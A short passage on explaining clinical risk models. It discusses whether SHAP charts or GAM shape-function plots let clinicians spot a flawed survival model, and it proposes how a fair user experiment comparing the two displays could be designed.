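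This shows that clinicians can sometimes recognise the more sensible model from SHAP charts, mainly when the charts differ a lot. SHAP charts are poorly suited to finding this flaw, because one patient's chart does not show whether predicted survival falls at every step from one stage to the next. The researchers found the flaw in partial dependence plots, where the line goes up when it should go down. Clinicians given those plots would probably have spotted it faster, but nobody tested this.

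A clean comparison of the two displays would need a GAM without pair terms. For such a model, SHAP values in log-odds match the heights of the curves, so any difference in decisions would come from the display. Some of the predictions should be wrong, and some clinicians should see only the predicted risk. The tasks should include a "what if" question, like the one about the corrected creatinine result, because the two displays differ most on such questions.

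An experiment comparing shape-function plots with SHAP charts could favor either one. Shape-function plots can be used to answer more questions but take longer to read, and a doctor with only a minute may never reach the relevant one.
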